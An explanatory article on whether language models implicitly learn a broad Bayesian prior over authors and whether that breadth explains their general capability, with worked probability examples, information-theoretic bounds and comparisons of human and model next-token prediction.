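# Do language models learn a broad prior over authors and speakers, and does it drive their general capability?

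## What is a prior over authors?

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Developers train it to predict how documents continue, using an enormous collection written mostly by people. Writers differ in knowledge, beliefs and style, so working out what sort of person is writing a passage makes it easier to predict. Some researchers have therefore argued that language models learn to infer the author of a text, although nobody labels the authors for them. A model's prior over authors is the set of probabilities it implicitly gives to different kinds of author before it receives any text. A further argument is that this prior is broader than any human being's, and that its breadth partly explains why a single model can draft a contract, debug a program and translate a poem.

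### Next-token prediction

A language model takes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) defines the model as a conditional probability distribution, P(next token | tokens so far). It gives the probability of each possible next token if the sequence came from the same source as the training text. To generate text, a program draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again.

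Training scores each prediction. If the model gave probability p to the token that actually came next, its loss on that token is −log₂ p bits. The loss is one bit for a token given probability 1/2, three bits for 1/8, and about ten bits for one in a thousand. The average over the training text is the cross-entropy loss, and training adjusts the network's internal numbers, its weights, to lower this average. It cannot fall to zero, because nobody's prose is wholly predictable. Training can remove only the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra bits per token that arise because the model's probabilities differ from those of the text. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) infer in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* that with enough representative data and complete training, the model's probabilities would approach the actual frequencies with which people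 continue a text. These frequencies are the target, although no real model reaches them and real training corpora are not a fair sample of humanity.

Developers call this stage pre-training, and a model that has had only pre-training is a base model. A base model continues documents, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, since people also write lists of questions. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, describe the older way of getting an assistant out of such a model, which was to put a transcript of helpful conversations (fourteen in one well-known prompt) before the user's request, so that the most likely continuation was another helpful reply. Developers now add post-training, in which they use example dialogues, human ratings or automatic rewards to adjust the weights until the assistant gives the kind of replies they want.

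### A corpus as a mixture

Suppose that every document in a corpus has one author and that authors come in kinds. The probability of a given text is then a sum over the kinds:

p(text) = Σ p(author) × p(text | author)

The prior, p(author), is the share of documents that this kind of author writes. The likelihood, p(text | author), is the probability that such an author would write exactly this text. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior, the probability of each kind of author given the text so far:

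p(author | text) = p(author) × p(text | author) / p(text)

In an invented corpus of notes about mushrooms, hobbyists wrote 90% of the notes and specialists wrote 10%. The word "hymenium", the technical name for a mushroom's spore-bearing surface, has probability 0.001 at each position in a hobbyist's text and 0.01 in a specialist's. The probability that a note is by a specialist and opens with this word is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0010, and the same probability for a hobbyist is 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.0009. If a note does open with the word, the probability that a specialist is writing therefore rises from 10% to 0.0010/0.0019, or about 53%. A second, independent occurrence multiplies each term by the same likelihood again and raises the probability to about 92%.

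The prediction for the next word also changes, because it is an average of the two authors' probabilities for that word, weighted by the posterior. After one occurrence of "hymenium", the probability that the next word is "hymenium" is 0.53 × 0.01 + 0.47 × 0.001, or about 0.0057, three times its initial value.

| Text read so far | Probability that a specialist is writing | Probability that the next word is "hymenium" | Loss if it is |
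|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 0.19% | 9.0 bits |
| "hymenium" once | 53% | 0.57% | 7.4 bits |
| "hymenium" twice | 92% | 0.93% | 6.8 bits |
| 100 words without "hymenium" | 4% | 0.14% | 9.5 bits |

The absence of distinctive words is also evidence, as the last row shows, though each ordinary word provides very little. The update also changes the probabilities of words that have not yet appeared. Once a specialist is the more likely author, Latin species names become more likely, as does everything else that specialists write more often than hobbyists.

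Multiplying word probabilities together to get p(text | author) assumes that the words are independent given the author. In real prose, a hobbyist who has just copied "hymenium" out of a field guide will probably use it again, so the second occurrence is weaker evidence about the author than the first. Bayes' rule still holds, but p(text | author) has to account for this dependence. Kang and colleagues write the general version for dialogue. They replace the sum with an integral over z, the unlabelled state of a speaker (emotions, beliefs, goals), and let the next utterance depend on both z and the conversation so far.

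Researchers disagree about whether a post-trained model is still such a mixture. In the formal statement of *the persona selection model*, post-training is another Bayesian update. Pre-training teaches the model a distribution over personas, the characters it can write as. Each training dialogue then gives more weight to the hypotheses about the assistant that predicted its reply and less weight to the rest. The result is still a distribution, which the user's prompt can shift further. Kang and colleagues think post-training removes most of this flexibility. On their account, the personality part of z almost stops depending on the conversation, because developers want one consistent voice. In their measurements, which fit this account, base models gave human replies roughly the same probability per token as their own samples, while instruction-tuned models gave human replies a much lower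 probability than their own. A very narrow posterior would produce similar results, so the two accounts may differ less than they seem to. Either way, the prior over authors is easiest to study in base models.

### Where the idea comes from

Two works from 2022 gave the idea its present form. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) describes a corpus as the output of a population of agents, each with beliefs and desires. An agent forms an intention to communicate something, and that intention produces an utterance. A language model is trained only on the utterances, but Andreas claims that current models, while predicting the next word, sometimes infer approximate and partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced the text, and that these representations then influence what the model generates. His example is a sentence that begins "The best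 evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that". To continue it plausibly, a model must predict what else a person who believes this about rutabagas would believe, even though the belief is false and hardly anyone holds it.

The pseudonymous researcher janus (2022) reached a similar view in *Simulators*, coming from AI safety, where people had mostly imagined advanced AI as an agent pursuing a goal. Janus describes the training objective as Bayes-optimal conditional inference "over the prior of the training distribution". The post calls the trained model a simulator and the characters in its output simulacra, and compares them to a set of physical laws and the things that move according to those laws. Janus attributes goals and beliefs to the simulacra rather than the simulator. In one anecdote from the post, a user told the model to simulate a "supersmart version of itself", and it immediately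 gave the correct answer. The blog Astral Codex Ten explained that the earlier prompt had called for the continuation of a text about a question, while the later one called for the continuation of a text in which a clever machine answers it. The anecdote is weak evidence, but it suggests why someone might connect the inferred author with capability.

janus also had a complaint about the mixture picture, and it is a fair one. If one says that the model holds a distribution over agents and that the prompt selects among them, it sounds as if there were a fixed stock to select from. Most prompts that produce coherent text never occurred in training, and they can describe people who never existed. The sum in the formula therefore cannot run over the actual contributors to the corpus alone. It has to run over combinations of traits, including combinations that no contributor had.

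Shanahan and colleagues took up the simulator picture the following year and illustrated it with a game of twenty questions. The player asks a chatbot to think of an object and then tries to guess it. When the player gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits all its answers. If the player regenerates that reply, the chatbot sometimes names a different object that fits equally well, because it never fixed on one. Shanahan and colleagues think of characters in the same way, as a distribution that the conversation gradually narrows. Marks and colleagues, whose 2026 account is among the fullest, credit the idea to Andreas, janus and several others.

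### What the prior is and is not

None of this requires the network to contain a list of authors. Older statistical models did keep one. *The Author-Topic Model for Authors and Documents* (Rosen-Zvi, Griffiths and colleagues, 2012) gives every named author in a set of conference papers and abstracts an explicit probability distribution over topics. A language model has only its weights and the predictions they produce, so its prior is implicit in those predictions. One could estimate it by having the model write many documents, each from an empty page, and counting what share read like the work of a specialist. Andreas did roughly this with a small network and an artificial encyclopedia. Shanahan and colleagues say they take no position on whether the network represents characters internally.

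The mixture formula assumes less than it seems to, because splitting the same corpus by topic or decade instead of by author gives the same sum. The claim that a model has a prior over authors is substantive only if evidence about the writer in one part of a text changes the model's predictions elsewhere, beyond what the topic would account for. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2025) offers partial theoretical support for this claim. It treats text as the product of hidden discrete concepts and proves that, under several conditions, a network that has learned next-token prediction represents the logarithms of those concepts' posterior probabilities, approximately and up to a linear transformation. One condition is that the text nearly determines the concepts behind it. The proof also assumes that once the concepts are fixed, the earlier words add nothing to the prediction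 of the next one. That holds in the mushroom example, but in ordinary prose it holds only if the "concepts" include much more than who is writing, so the theorem supports hidden variables in general and does not single out authors.

"Author" can mean a particular person, a type such as "specialist", or a bundle of traits. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) define a persona as the hidden characteristics (traits, values, style) that persist across one speaker's documents, and they allow that someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends has a single persona. Predicting the dialogue in a novel takes a model of both the author and the characters. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) cautions that many characters a model can play may have no stable, recognisable profile. Some text has no author in the everyday sense, and Andreas notes that training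 corpora contain the output of automated processes. A model can predict a server log more easily if it has identified the program that produced it. Here, "author" covers all of these, including programs.

A prior over authors is also different from a prior about the world. Suppose a model gives a 30% probability to "yes" after the question of whether the moon landings were faked. This may be an accurate prediction about authors if the preceding text came from a forum where about 30% of contributors would say yes, though it would be alarming as a belief about the landings. Andreas argues that when people with incompatible beliefs wrote the corpus, we should not expect the model as a whole to hold any belief about a disputed proposition, because the beliefs belong to the individual agents it models in context. Facts about the world still matter to prediction. *Simulators* gives the example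 of the year in a timestamp, which depends more on the state of the world than on anyone's aims.

### The two claims

General capability means good performance across many unrelated tasks, including tasks that were not in training. Skill at imitating more kinds of people does not count towards it, because a broad prior would then improve capability by definition.

The argument about breadth and capability draws on several writers. Andreas supplies the inference from text to author. *Simulators* comes closest to the step from there to capability, with the remark that what a model can learn from a dataset has its ceiling in the regularities that all the examples jointly reveal, and not in the best single example. Shanahan and colleagues say something related, that the simulator's capacity is at least the sum of the capacities of all the characters it can produce. Put together and made explicit,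 the argument rests on two claims:

1. The breadth claim: a language model trained on the writing of very many people acquires a prior that covers more kinds of author, and distinguishes them more finely, than any single human's does.
2. The capability claim: this breadth is one of the causes of the model's general capability, so that a model with a narrower prior, but otherwise as similar as possible, would do worse across unrelated tasks.

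The breadth claim could be true and the capability claim false. A corpus with more authors usually also has more facts and worked solutions, which could explain the capability without the prior. Marks and colleagues give the example of a document containing the problem 347 × 28 and the start of a solution. Continuing the document correctly requires the algorithm for long multiplication, whoever the author is. In the mixture formula, that ability is part of p(text | author), and it would be just as useful to a model trained only on text by one arithmetic teacher.

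## Why would predicting text produce a prior wider than any person's?

The argument for the breadth claim has five premises:

1. Text carries information about its author.
2. A model that uses this information has a lower loss.
3. A large corpus contains far more kinds of author than one person ever meets.
4. Covering all of these kinds lowers the loss further than covering only the common ones.
5. A person has neither comparable exposure nor comparable pressure to predict what strangers will write.

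Experiments support the premises about text and loss. The advantage of covering every kind of author or speaker follows mathematically from conditions that real networks only partly meet. The evidence for the comparison with people is rougher.

### What knowing the author is worth

Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, trained a separate small network on each of eight novelists, among them Jane Austen, Charles Dickens and Mark Twain. Every network trained on the same amount of text, 643,041 tokens, until it reached the same loss. They then measured each network's loss on a held-out book by each novelist. In all ten repetitions, the network trained on a novelist's other books had the lowest loss on that novelist's held-out book.

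Subject matter could explain much of this, since the novelists wrote about different things (Melville about the sea, for example). The researchers therefore replaced every content word with a placeholder, leaving only function words such as "the" and "of", and trained the networks again. The networks still reliably favoured the right author for five of the eight. Networks trained on the Oz books of L. Frank Baum and Ruth Plumly Thompson also favoured the right author on a non-Oz book by each. So some of the signal comes from how an author writes, not only from the subject. This was an easy test, though, because it involved only eight novelists and had whole books to compare.

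Other experiments suggest how many bits knowing the author can remove from the loss. They report perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the loss in bits, so a ratio between two perplexities converts into a difference in bits. In *Human Language Modeling* (2022), Soni, Matero and colleagues gave a model a running summary of a social media user's earlier posts. On 2,000 users absent from the training data, perplexity fell from 48.51 to 26.11, a reduction of 0.89 bits per token. This overstates how much knowing the author helps, because the comparison model had trained on single messages and had a shorter context. Old posts also reveal a person's favourite topics as well as their character. *From Word Vectors to Multimodal Embeddings* (2024), a survey, cites a smaller gain. Supplementing general word representations with ones fitted to the individual writer lowered perplexity by 4.7%,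 or about 0.07 bits per prediction.

The benefit of knowing the author also depends on how much of the document has already appeared. In experiments by Rosen-Zvi and colleagues, a model with information about who wrote a paper predicted its words better than an ordinary topic model when both were given only a small part of the paper. The author's name provides information that the model would otherwise have to get from later text.

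### The cost of ignoring the author

Consider two predictors of a text of n tokens. One of them gives every token the average of all authors' probabilities, weighted by the prior, and never changes the weights. Compared with a predictor that knows who is writing, it loses on average

n × KL(author || average)

extra bits, where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence per token between this author and the average. The loss grows in proportion to the length of the text.

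The other predictor is the Bayesian mixture from the mushroom example, which updates the weights after every token. No term in its sum over authors is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any one of them:

p(text) ≥ p(author) × p(text | author)

Taking −log₂ of both sides reverses the inequality:

−log₂ p(text) ≤ −log₂ p(text | author) + log₂(1/p(author))

The left side is the mixture's total loss, and the first term on the right is the loss of a predictor given the author from the start. The mixture's total loss is therefore at most log₂(1/p(author)) bits higher than that predictor's, however long the text is. This holds for every text, even if the words are not independent. The result is standard in information theory. Grünwald's *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* presents the mixture as a "universal" model, one that does nearly as well as the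 best source in a set even though that source isn't specified in advance.

Suppose an author differs from the average by 0.05 bits per token, a little less than the gain in the survey, and there are a billion equally likely authors. The ceiling for the mixture is then log₂(1,000,000,000), or about 30 bits.

| Length of text | Extra loss if the predictor ignores the author | Most that the mixture can lose |
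|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 5 bits | 30 bits |
| 600 tokens | 30 bits | 30 bits |
| 2,000 tokens | 100 bits | 30 bits |
| 10,000 tokens | 500 bits | 30 bits |

By about 600 tokens the mixture is certain to have caught up, and at 2,000 it is at least 70 bits ahead. The 30-bit loss in the first row is an upper limit, and the expected loss on a short post is much smaller. Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2024) prove in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of In-Context Learning* that no predictor has a lower expected loss than the Bayesian one when the documents come from the prior, so the mixture is never behind on average over authors. They also show that its expected extra loss, compared with a predictor that knows the text's hidden source, equals the mutual information between the text and that source. Here, that is the number of bits the text reveals about who wrote it. No text can reveal more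 than 30 bits about which of a billion people is its author, and a short post reveals only a few, so the mixture loses little on it. The mixture also has little to gain on a short post, because a predictor that ignored the author would lose only 5 bits in 100 tokens.

### Why rare authors count

If a model gives a kind of author zero probability, the ceiling on its extra loss disappears, because log₂(1/0) is infinite. The posterior settles on the nearest kind the model covers, and the model keeps incurring extra loss at every token from the difference between the two.

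Adding a missing kind of author to the prior takes probability from the other kinds, which slightly raises the model's loss on their documents. If the missing kind writes one document in a million, the increase is about 0.0000014 bits per document. On a document by that kind of author, identifying the source adds at most 20 bits. Leaving the kind out would instead add 100 bits over 2,000 tokens if the nearest alternative were worse by 0.05 bits per token. Including it therefore saves 80 bits once in a million documents, or 0.00008 bits per document on average, about 55 times the increase on other documents. For a kind that writes one document in a billion, the benefit is still nearly 50 times the increase.

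Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, tested whether transformers, the networks behind current language models, behave like this. In their simplest experiment, biased coins stood in for authors. They trained one network on coins that land heads either 20% or 80% of the time, and another on coins with every possible bias. On 20% and 80% coins, the narrowly trained network lost 2.293 fewer bits over 256 tosses than the broadly trained one, close to the 2.290 calculated for ideal Bayesian predictors. The networks had learned both how coins behave and how common each kind of coin was, which is a prior in the strict sense. For a fair coin, which the narrow training had excluded, the same mathematics implies that an ideal narrow predictor would lose about 70 bits over 256 tosses and an ideal broad one about 3.

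Feder and Urbanke also tested networks on artificial sources of a kind absent from training. They calculated that the loss of an ideal predictor with the same prior would stay at 2.237 bits per token however long the sequence was. After 1,024 tokens, their network's loss was 2.309 bits per token.

### Ideal learners and real ones

A benefit of 0.00008 bits per document is tiny, even though it is 55 times what the learner gives up to get it. A real network has a limited number of weights and limited training, and it can lower its loss much more by learning grammar and common facts. The inequality shows that covering a rare kind of author would help an ideal learner, but a network of a given size may not learn to do it.

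Feder and Urbanke built sequences from an alphabet of 16 symbols, where each symbol stood for a pair of values from two separate processes and the code changed from one sequence to the next. After 1,024 tokens, the ideal predictor was 0.038 bits per token worse than one that knew everything about the source, and a Bayesian predictor that ignored the pairing was 0.124 bits worse. Networks with two layers did no better than the Bayesian predictor, at 0.143 and 0.134 bits, but networks with eight layers and more training reached 0.040. The small networks had missed the hidden structure, and the larger ones had found nearly all of it. The number of possible codes was enormous, but every sequence used one, so training provided plenty of examples, whereas it would provide few of a rare kind of author.

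Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, prove a theorem that does not assume a Bayesian learner. It concerns recurrent neural networks, an older design that processes text one token at a time and keeps a running memory. Suppose a test examines a passage and the k tokens after it, and can tell the model's continuations from those in the training text with an advantage of ε over chance. Cao and Vempala show how to use the test to reweight the model's continuations, which gives a slightly larger network whose loss is lower by at least ε²/4k. So if making the network slightly larger no longer lowers the best achievable loss by that much, no recurrent network of limited size can carry out such a test. Minimising the loss achieves this without anyone having to identify the tests.

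The theorem applies to authors, though it does not mention them. One possible test is whether a passage that starts in a specialist's manner continues in a hobbyist's. If a small network could carry out that test, a model that satisfies the theorem must keep writing like the right kind of author for at least k tokens.

However, the theorem assumes that training finds the lowest loss a network of the given size can reach, which no practical method guarantees. The resulting network's running time may grow exponentially, and Cao and Vempala leave open how much training text it would take. The guarantee is also weakest for rare authors, because a test's advantage is averaged over all documents. A model could be completely wrong about any kind of author whose share of the documents is below ε without violating the guarantee. One could choose a smaller ε, but the bound on the network's size grows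 as 1/ε⁴, so going from one in a hundred to one in a million multiplies the bound by 10¹⁶. The theorem is therefore good support for the claim that models learn to continue as the right kind of author when that kind is common, but very little support for the claim that they learn a broad prior.

### How fine does the prior have to be?

Telling a billion people apart takes thirty yes-or-no facts, since 2³⁰ is about a billion. Much of the benefit may come from the first few. Suppose that ten such traits account for 90% of the gap between an author and the average, and that the remaining 10% is 0.005 bits per token. A model that infers only these traits loses at most 10 bits in choosing among 1,024 types. It also keeps losing the 0.005 bits per token because it treats everyone of one type alike. Over 2,000 tokens it loses at most 20 bits, compared with at most 30 for a model that tries to identify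 the individual. The prior over individuals has the better guarantee only beyond 4,000 tokens, and many web pages are shorter than that. An exact mixture over individuals would still do at least as well on average at any length, but a network with limited capacity could get most of the benefit from the ten traits.

Whether a few traits are enough has to be tested. Soni, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Pre-trained Human Language Models*, compared models trained with a group attribute, such as age, with models trained with an individual's own earlier posts. Individual history alone worked best for judging the topic or stance of a single message, and adding the group attribute made the results worse. The combination worked best for estimating a person's age and openness to new ideas from many posts. An age group is evidently a poor substitute for the individual. But the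 study measured performance on these tasks, not the loss on text, and results for one attribute may not hold for ten.

Many traits, such as formality, vary by degree. No finite list covers every level, so the constant ceiling on extra loss no longer applies. *Asymptotically Minimax Regret by Bayes Mixtures* (2024) analyzes sources that have continuously adjustable parameters and produce independent symbols. For these sources, the smallest extra loss a predictor can guarantee grows as (d/2) log₂ n, where d is the number of parameters and n is the length of the text. Doubling the length adds half a bit for each parameter, but it doubles the loss from ignoring the author. The argument therefore still holds for long texts but is weaker for short ones.

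Like the mixture formula, this mathematics applies to situations, subjects and genres as well as authors, and it favours a broad prior over all of them for the same reason. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (Kong, Dexheimer and Schmidt-Hieber, 2026) describes text as produced jointly by a factor common to all documents and a hidden context specific to each. In the paper's example, a story about friends meeting in a bar makes "beer" a likely next word long after the word "bar" appeared. The hidden context here is a situation, and the sentence would continue in much the same way whoever was telling the story. Kong and colleagues call their model a starting point for analysis, not a realistic account of text. Evidence that authors in particular matter has to come from experiments such as the one with function words.

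### What one person meets

Someone who hears and reads 50,000 words a day, a generous estimate, takes in about 1.5 billion words over eighty years. Meta trained Llama 3, a family of language models from 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens. At the usual rate of three-quarters of a word per token, that is more than 7,000 lifetimes of words.

A corpus with more words doesn't necessarily represent more people, since one person could have written all of it. But each person also meets a limited number of others. Someone who met ten strangers every day for eighty years would meet 292,000 people, most of them for a few minutes. The anthropologist Robin Dunbar estimated that people can maintain about 150 stable relationships, and counts that include looser acquaintances reach several hundred. Reading adds more, including dead authors and invented characters, but few people read more than a few thousand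 books.

Soni and colleagues (2022) trained a small academic model on posts by 96,000 people, each of whom had written at least 50 posts and 1,000 words. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 6,400 hours to read even this minimum, or about three years of full-time work. A person could do this, but nobody does, and nobody would remember much of it. A web-scale corpus is far larger.

These figures make it hard to dispute that a training corpus includes more individuals than any person encounters, but it is less certain that it includes more kinds of people. A million similar product reviews add little breadth, and people who write nothing online hardly appear in a corpus, though a bus driver meets them every day.

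### How well people know the range of others

People who make a certain choice tend to think it is more common than people who make the opposite choice think it is. Psychologists call this the false consensus effect, but some of it is sound reasoning from a small sample. Suppose someone has no idea how many people would accept an offer, and treats every percentage as equally likely. If they would accept it themselves, that is one observation, and Bayes' rule raises their estimate from 50% to 67%. Someone who would refuse lowers their estimate to 33%, and neither has made a mistake. The effect is an error only to the extent that people keep giving their own case this much weight when they have better evidence about everyone else.

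Mirta Galesic and colleagues have proposed a related explanation, social sampling, in which people estimate how common something is in the population by recalling people they know. Friends and relatives tend to resemble one another in income, education and opinions, so the sample is biased even if the person remembers each of them accurately. If this is right, the main limit on the human prior is whom people have met, which fits the premise about exposure. A language model would also be vulnerable to this problem, since its corpus is a biased sample of a different kind.

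Exposure to text differs from pressure to predict it, and a lifetime of reading evidently does not train people to predict text well. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) tested how well people predict the next token of web text, scoring their single best guess in one experiment and measuring perplexity in another. People did consistently worse in both than GPT-2-large and GPT-Neo-1.3B, which were small models even then. But this is weak evidence of how well people understand authors, because a reader may know exactly what sort of person is writing and still be bad at assigning probabilities to fragments of words.

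People can also suffer serious harm from misjudging a business partner or a spouse, while a language model faces no comparable consequences for mispredicting a token. This gives people a strong reason to understand a few dozen others very well, mostly people they already deal with, and to predict what they will do more than how they will word it. It gives them hardly any reason to learn, for example, how Victorian botanists and geologists differed in their use of semicolons.

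The best objection to comparing people and models by word count is that people learn from much richer contact than text. They hear tone of voice, see what others do after saying something, and can ask questions. An evening with a stranger may reveal more than a thousand of the stranger's posts. People also have bodies and emotions like those of the people they are trying to understand, so they can draw on their own experience when they lack other evidence.

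The reply is strongest against the part of the breadth claim about how finely a prior distinguishes authors. A father is probably better than any model trained on public text at predicting which of his two daughters would write a given message, and a person's prior may be finer than a model's for the people they know well. Rich contact adds much less to the number of kinds of people a prior covers, because nobody spends an evening with most kinds. The premises therefore support a narrower claim, that a model covers more kinds of writer than any person does and distinguishes them more finely where the person has had little or no contact with them.

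## How does breadth over authors differ from superhuman skill?

A model's prior over authors could cover more kinds of writer than anyone has ever met, and the model could still be no better than those writers at anything they do. Loss on unfamiliar text measures the model's skill at prediction. Its skill at other tasks has to be measured by results, such as games won or illnesses correctly diagnosed, and is superhuman only if those results are better than the best human's. Pre-training rewards only prediction, so a low loss doesn't by itself establish breadth over authors or skill at other tasks.

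### Four grades of "better than humans"

"Better than humans" can mean several things, even for a single task. *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (Cunningham, 2023) defines four grades for a computer that has learned to predict people's answers. Let a be the correct answer to a question, c the computer's answer, and hᵢ the answer of person i in a group of m people. Each grade sets a different limit on the computer's error, E[(a − c)²], where E is the average over all questions.

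Suppose three people estimate the depth of a lake and the height of a tower. A diver overestimates the lake by 1 metre and the tower by 6. A builder underestimates the lake by 5 metres and overestimates the tower by 1. A teacher overestimates the lake by 4 metres and the tower by 2.

| Grade | The computer's error is no larger than | Formula for the limit | Limit in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
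| Weak | the average person's error | (1/m) Σᵢ E[(a − hᵢ)²] | 13.8 |
| Medium | the error of everyone's averaged answer | E[(a − (1/m) Σᵢ hᵢ)²] | 4.5 |
| Strong | the error of the best person | minᵢ E[(a − hᵢ)²] | 10 |
| Super-strong | the error of whoever is best on each question | E[minᵢ (a − hᵢ)²] | 1 |

The last formula corrects a slip in Cunningham's version, which takes the minimum before taking the absolute values of the errors. The teacher is the best person overall, although the diver knows more about lakes and the builder knows more about towers. Cunningham notes that the medium and strong grades have no fixed order. In this example, the averaged answer beats the teacher because the three mistakes about the lake cancel out. If everyone had overestimated everything, the most accurate person would have beaten the average.

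Suppose a model has learned all three people perfectly and answers each question by imitating one of them. If it picks the person at random, its expected error is 13.8, which barely meets the weak grade. If the prompt leads it to imitate the teacher, its error is 10, which equals the strong limit. It does best when it can infer the likely author from the question, since divers mostly write about lakes and builders about towers. It then answers the first question like the diver and the second like the builder, with an error of 1. That is lower than any individual's error and equals the super-strong limit. The model can't beat that limit, because each of its answers is one that somebody in the group would have given.

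So breadth alone secures only the weak grade. The medium grade also requires someone to average the model's answers. The strong grade depends on choosing the right author, and to exceed it a model also needs a corpus in which people mostly write about what they know. Cunningham thinks language models work as well as they do only because people tend to write this way. He conjectures that if the diver and the builder had both written about everything, the model would learn a blend of the two and do worse than each of them on their own subject.

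Cunningham thinks an imitator can easily reach the first three grades, but that the super-strong grade takes something more, such as combining what different people know into an answer none of them could give. This isn't quite right for small groups, because averaging alone gives the exact depth of the lake even though all three people are wrong. In a large crowd, though, somebody is usually almost right by luck, which makes the limit very strict.

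### Cases that separate them

A chess engine such as Stockfish plays far better than any human, but it lacks breadth. Its developers built it to find strong moves, and it has no prior over players. It would predict a beginner's moves poorly, because beginners often play bad ones.

A model that imitated every weak chess player perfectly would have great breadth but little skill. From the opening moves, it could infer that a player brings the queen out early and overlooks knights, and it could predict the blunders that follow. It would predict these players as well as anything could, but it would lose to any decent club player. A model can cancel out individual mistakes by always choosing the most common move instead of imitating one player at a time, and this is how some chess models outplay the people they learned from.

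Cunningham's own example is harder to classify. Language models can write a Shakespearean sonnet about a particular episode of a television show, which he says arguably no human can do. That is too strong as a claim about skill, because a good poet could watch the episode and write a better sonnet. But few people have both kinds of knowledge ready. If one person in a thousand could write a decent sonnet, one in a thousand remembers the episode well, and the two are independent, only about 8,000 people in the world could do it without preparation. A model that has learned the two separately can combine them even if none of the 8,000 ever wrote such a poem. Breadth might supply this sort of capability, but it isn't clear that the model needs breadth over authors, since knowing the rules of the sonnet and the plot of the episode might be enough.

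Suppose a tenant asks what to do about mould in a flat where a child has asthma. A good answer draws on medicine, building science and housing law. A model that is only competent in all three could give a better answer than a doctor, a surveyor or a lawyer working alone, although each of them could correct it on their own subject. Across the three subjects, the model would reach the strong grade but not the super-strong one, and it would do no better than the three professionals working together.

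### Contests between people and models

In 2022, Shlegeris and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that people were worse than small language models at predicting web text. In one of their two online games, 60 people read random passages token by token, guessing each token before they saw it. Over 18,530 guesses, they were right 29% of the time, against 56% for GPT-3, the largest model in the comparison. Even GPT-Neo-125M, less than a thousandth the size of GPT-3, beat every player. Practice hardly helped, as the seven people who guessed more than 500 tokens each, which took about five hours, scored between 26% and 32%.

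The gap shrank considerably when the researchers counted only whole-word tokens. Unfamiliar word fragments may have made the task harder for people, or the filter may have removed many of the rare names that models have learned.

Perplexity is harder to measure in people, because nobody can state a probability for each of 50,000 possible tokens. The other game showed 54 people two candidates, the token that really came next and one that the model GPT-2-small had generated. Players chose one of eleven probabilities, from 1% to 99%, that a given candidate was the real one. The answers provide estimates of the ratio h(x)/h(y), where h(y) is a person's probability for the real token y and h(x) is the probability for some other token x. All the probabilities must sum to one, so

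h(y) = 1 / Σₓ [h(x)/h(y)]

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The researchers estimated it from a sample of tokens, and people came out worse than GPT-2-small. This result is less secure than the one for single guesses. The method assumes that everyone has the same probabilities for a given passage, and it penalises overconfidence heavily. Shlegeris and colleagues think that part of the deficit was poor calibration and not poor knowledge of language.

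A model can be superhuman at predicting text and still write poorly. GPT-2 predicted text better than people did but wrote much less coherently. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one reasonable continuation, while a predictor has to weigh every plausible one, even when the differences between them wouldn't matter to any reader.

Later measurements are less direct and come mostly from research on reading. People read predictable words faster, so reading times show roughly how predictable each word was to them. Oh and Linzen (2025), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, compared reading times with the probabilities from a wide range of models. Models that predicted text better also matched the reading times better, but only up to a point. Beyond it, better prediction made the match worse, because the models gave high probabilities to words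 that human readers did not find predictable.

Oh and Linzen attribute models' lead over people in prediction mainly to memory. A model that has learned that Elvis Presley was born in Tupelo can predict "Tupelo" where many readers cannot, and it can repeat a phrase from thousands of words earlier that a reader has forgotten. Neither advantage involves identifying the author. They also hypothesize that models store more idioms from different dialects and registers than a person can, which comes closer to breadth over authors. So a model's lead in prediction is weak evidence that its prior over authors is broader than a person's.

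The size of that lead is also uncertain, because the human data are coarse and may miss words that people expect but don't give as their single best guess. In one of Oh and Linzen's examples, 41 people completed a sentence that should end with the name of the astronomer Carrington. With 41 answers, a word that one person gives scores 2.4%, and anything less common usually scores zero. Nair and Oh (2026), in *Clozing the Gap*, found evidence that this coarseness is one reason model probabilities predict reading effort better than human completions do.

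### Predicting an author and being one

Yudkowsky (2023) argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that predicting a text can demand more intelligence than writing it. He is replying to the claim that a model trained on human text cannot become more capable than the humans who wrote it. One of his examples is a list of products of two primes, each followed by its factors. An author who starts with 89 and 97 can write "8633, 89, 97" after a single multiplication, but a model has to factorise 8633 to predict "89". No publicly known method is practical for primes of 300 digits, and a model that cannot factorise loses about 3.3 bits on each digit of the first prime, or roughly 1,000 bits in all. The author could be a program a few lines long, and identifying it with certainty would not make the first factor any easier to predict.

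Predicting a report about the world can also be harder than writing it. A scientist who writes a results section only has to record what happened, whereas a model predicting that section would have to work out the result. AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* gives an example, credited to Yudkowsky and Soares, of doctors writing case histories of a disease they do not understand. To predict the next symptom accurately, a model would need something like a theory of the disease.

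In other examples, the text is hard to predict because of who wrote it. People make mistakes, and a model lowers its loss by predicting which ones. Yudkowsky imagines a person making up a series of nonsense words that ends with "mongo", and a mind that could give "mongo" a probability of 20% after reading the person's entire social media history. Predicting a word that the person made up without effort would take extraordinary knowledge of them. At that extreme, a very detailed prior over authors would amount to superhuman skill, though only at prediction.

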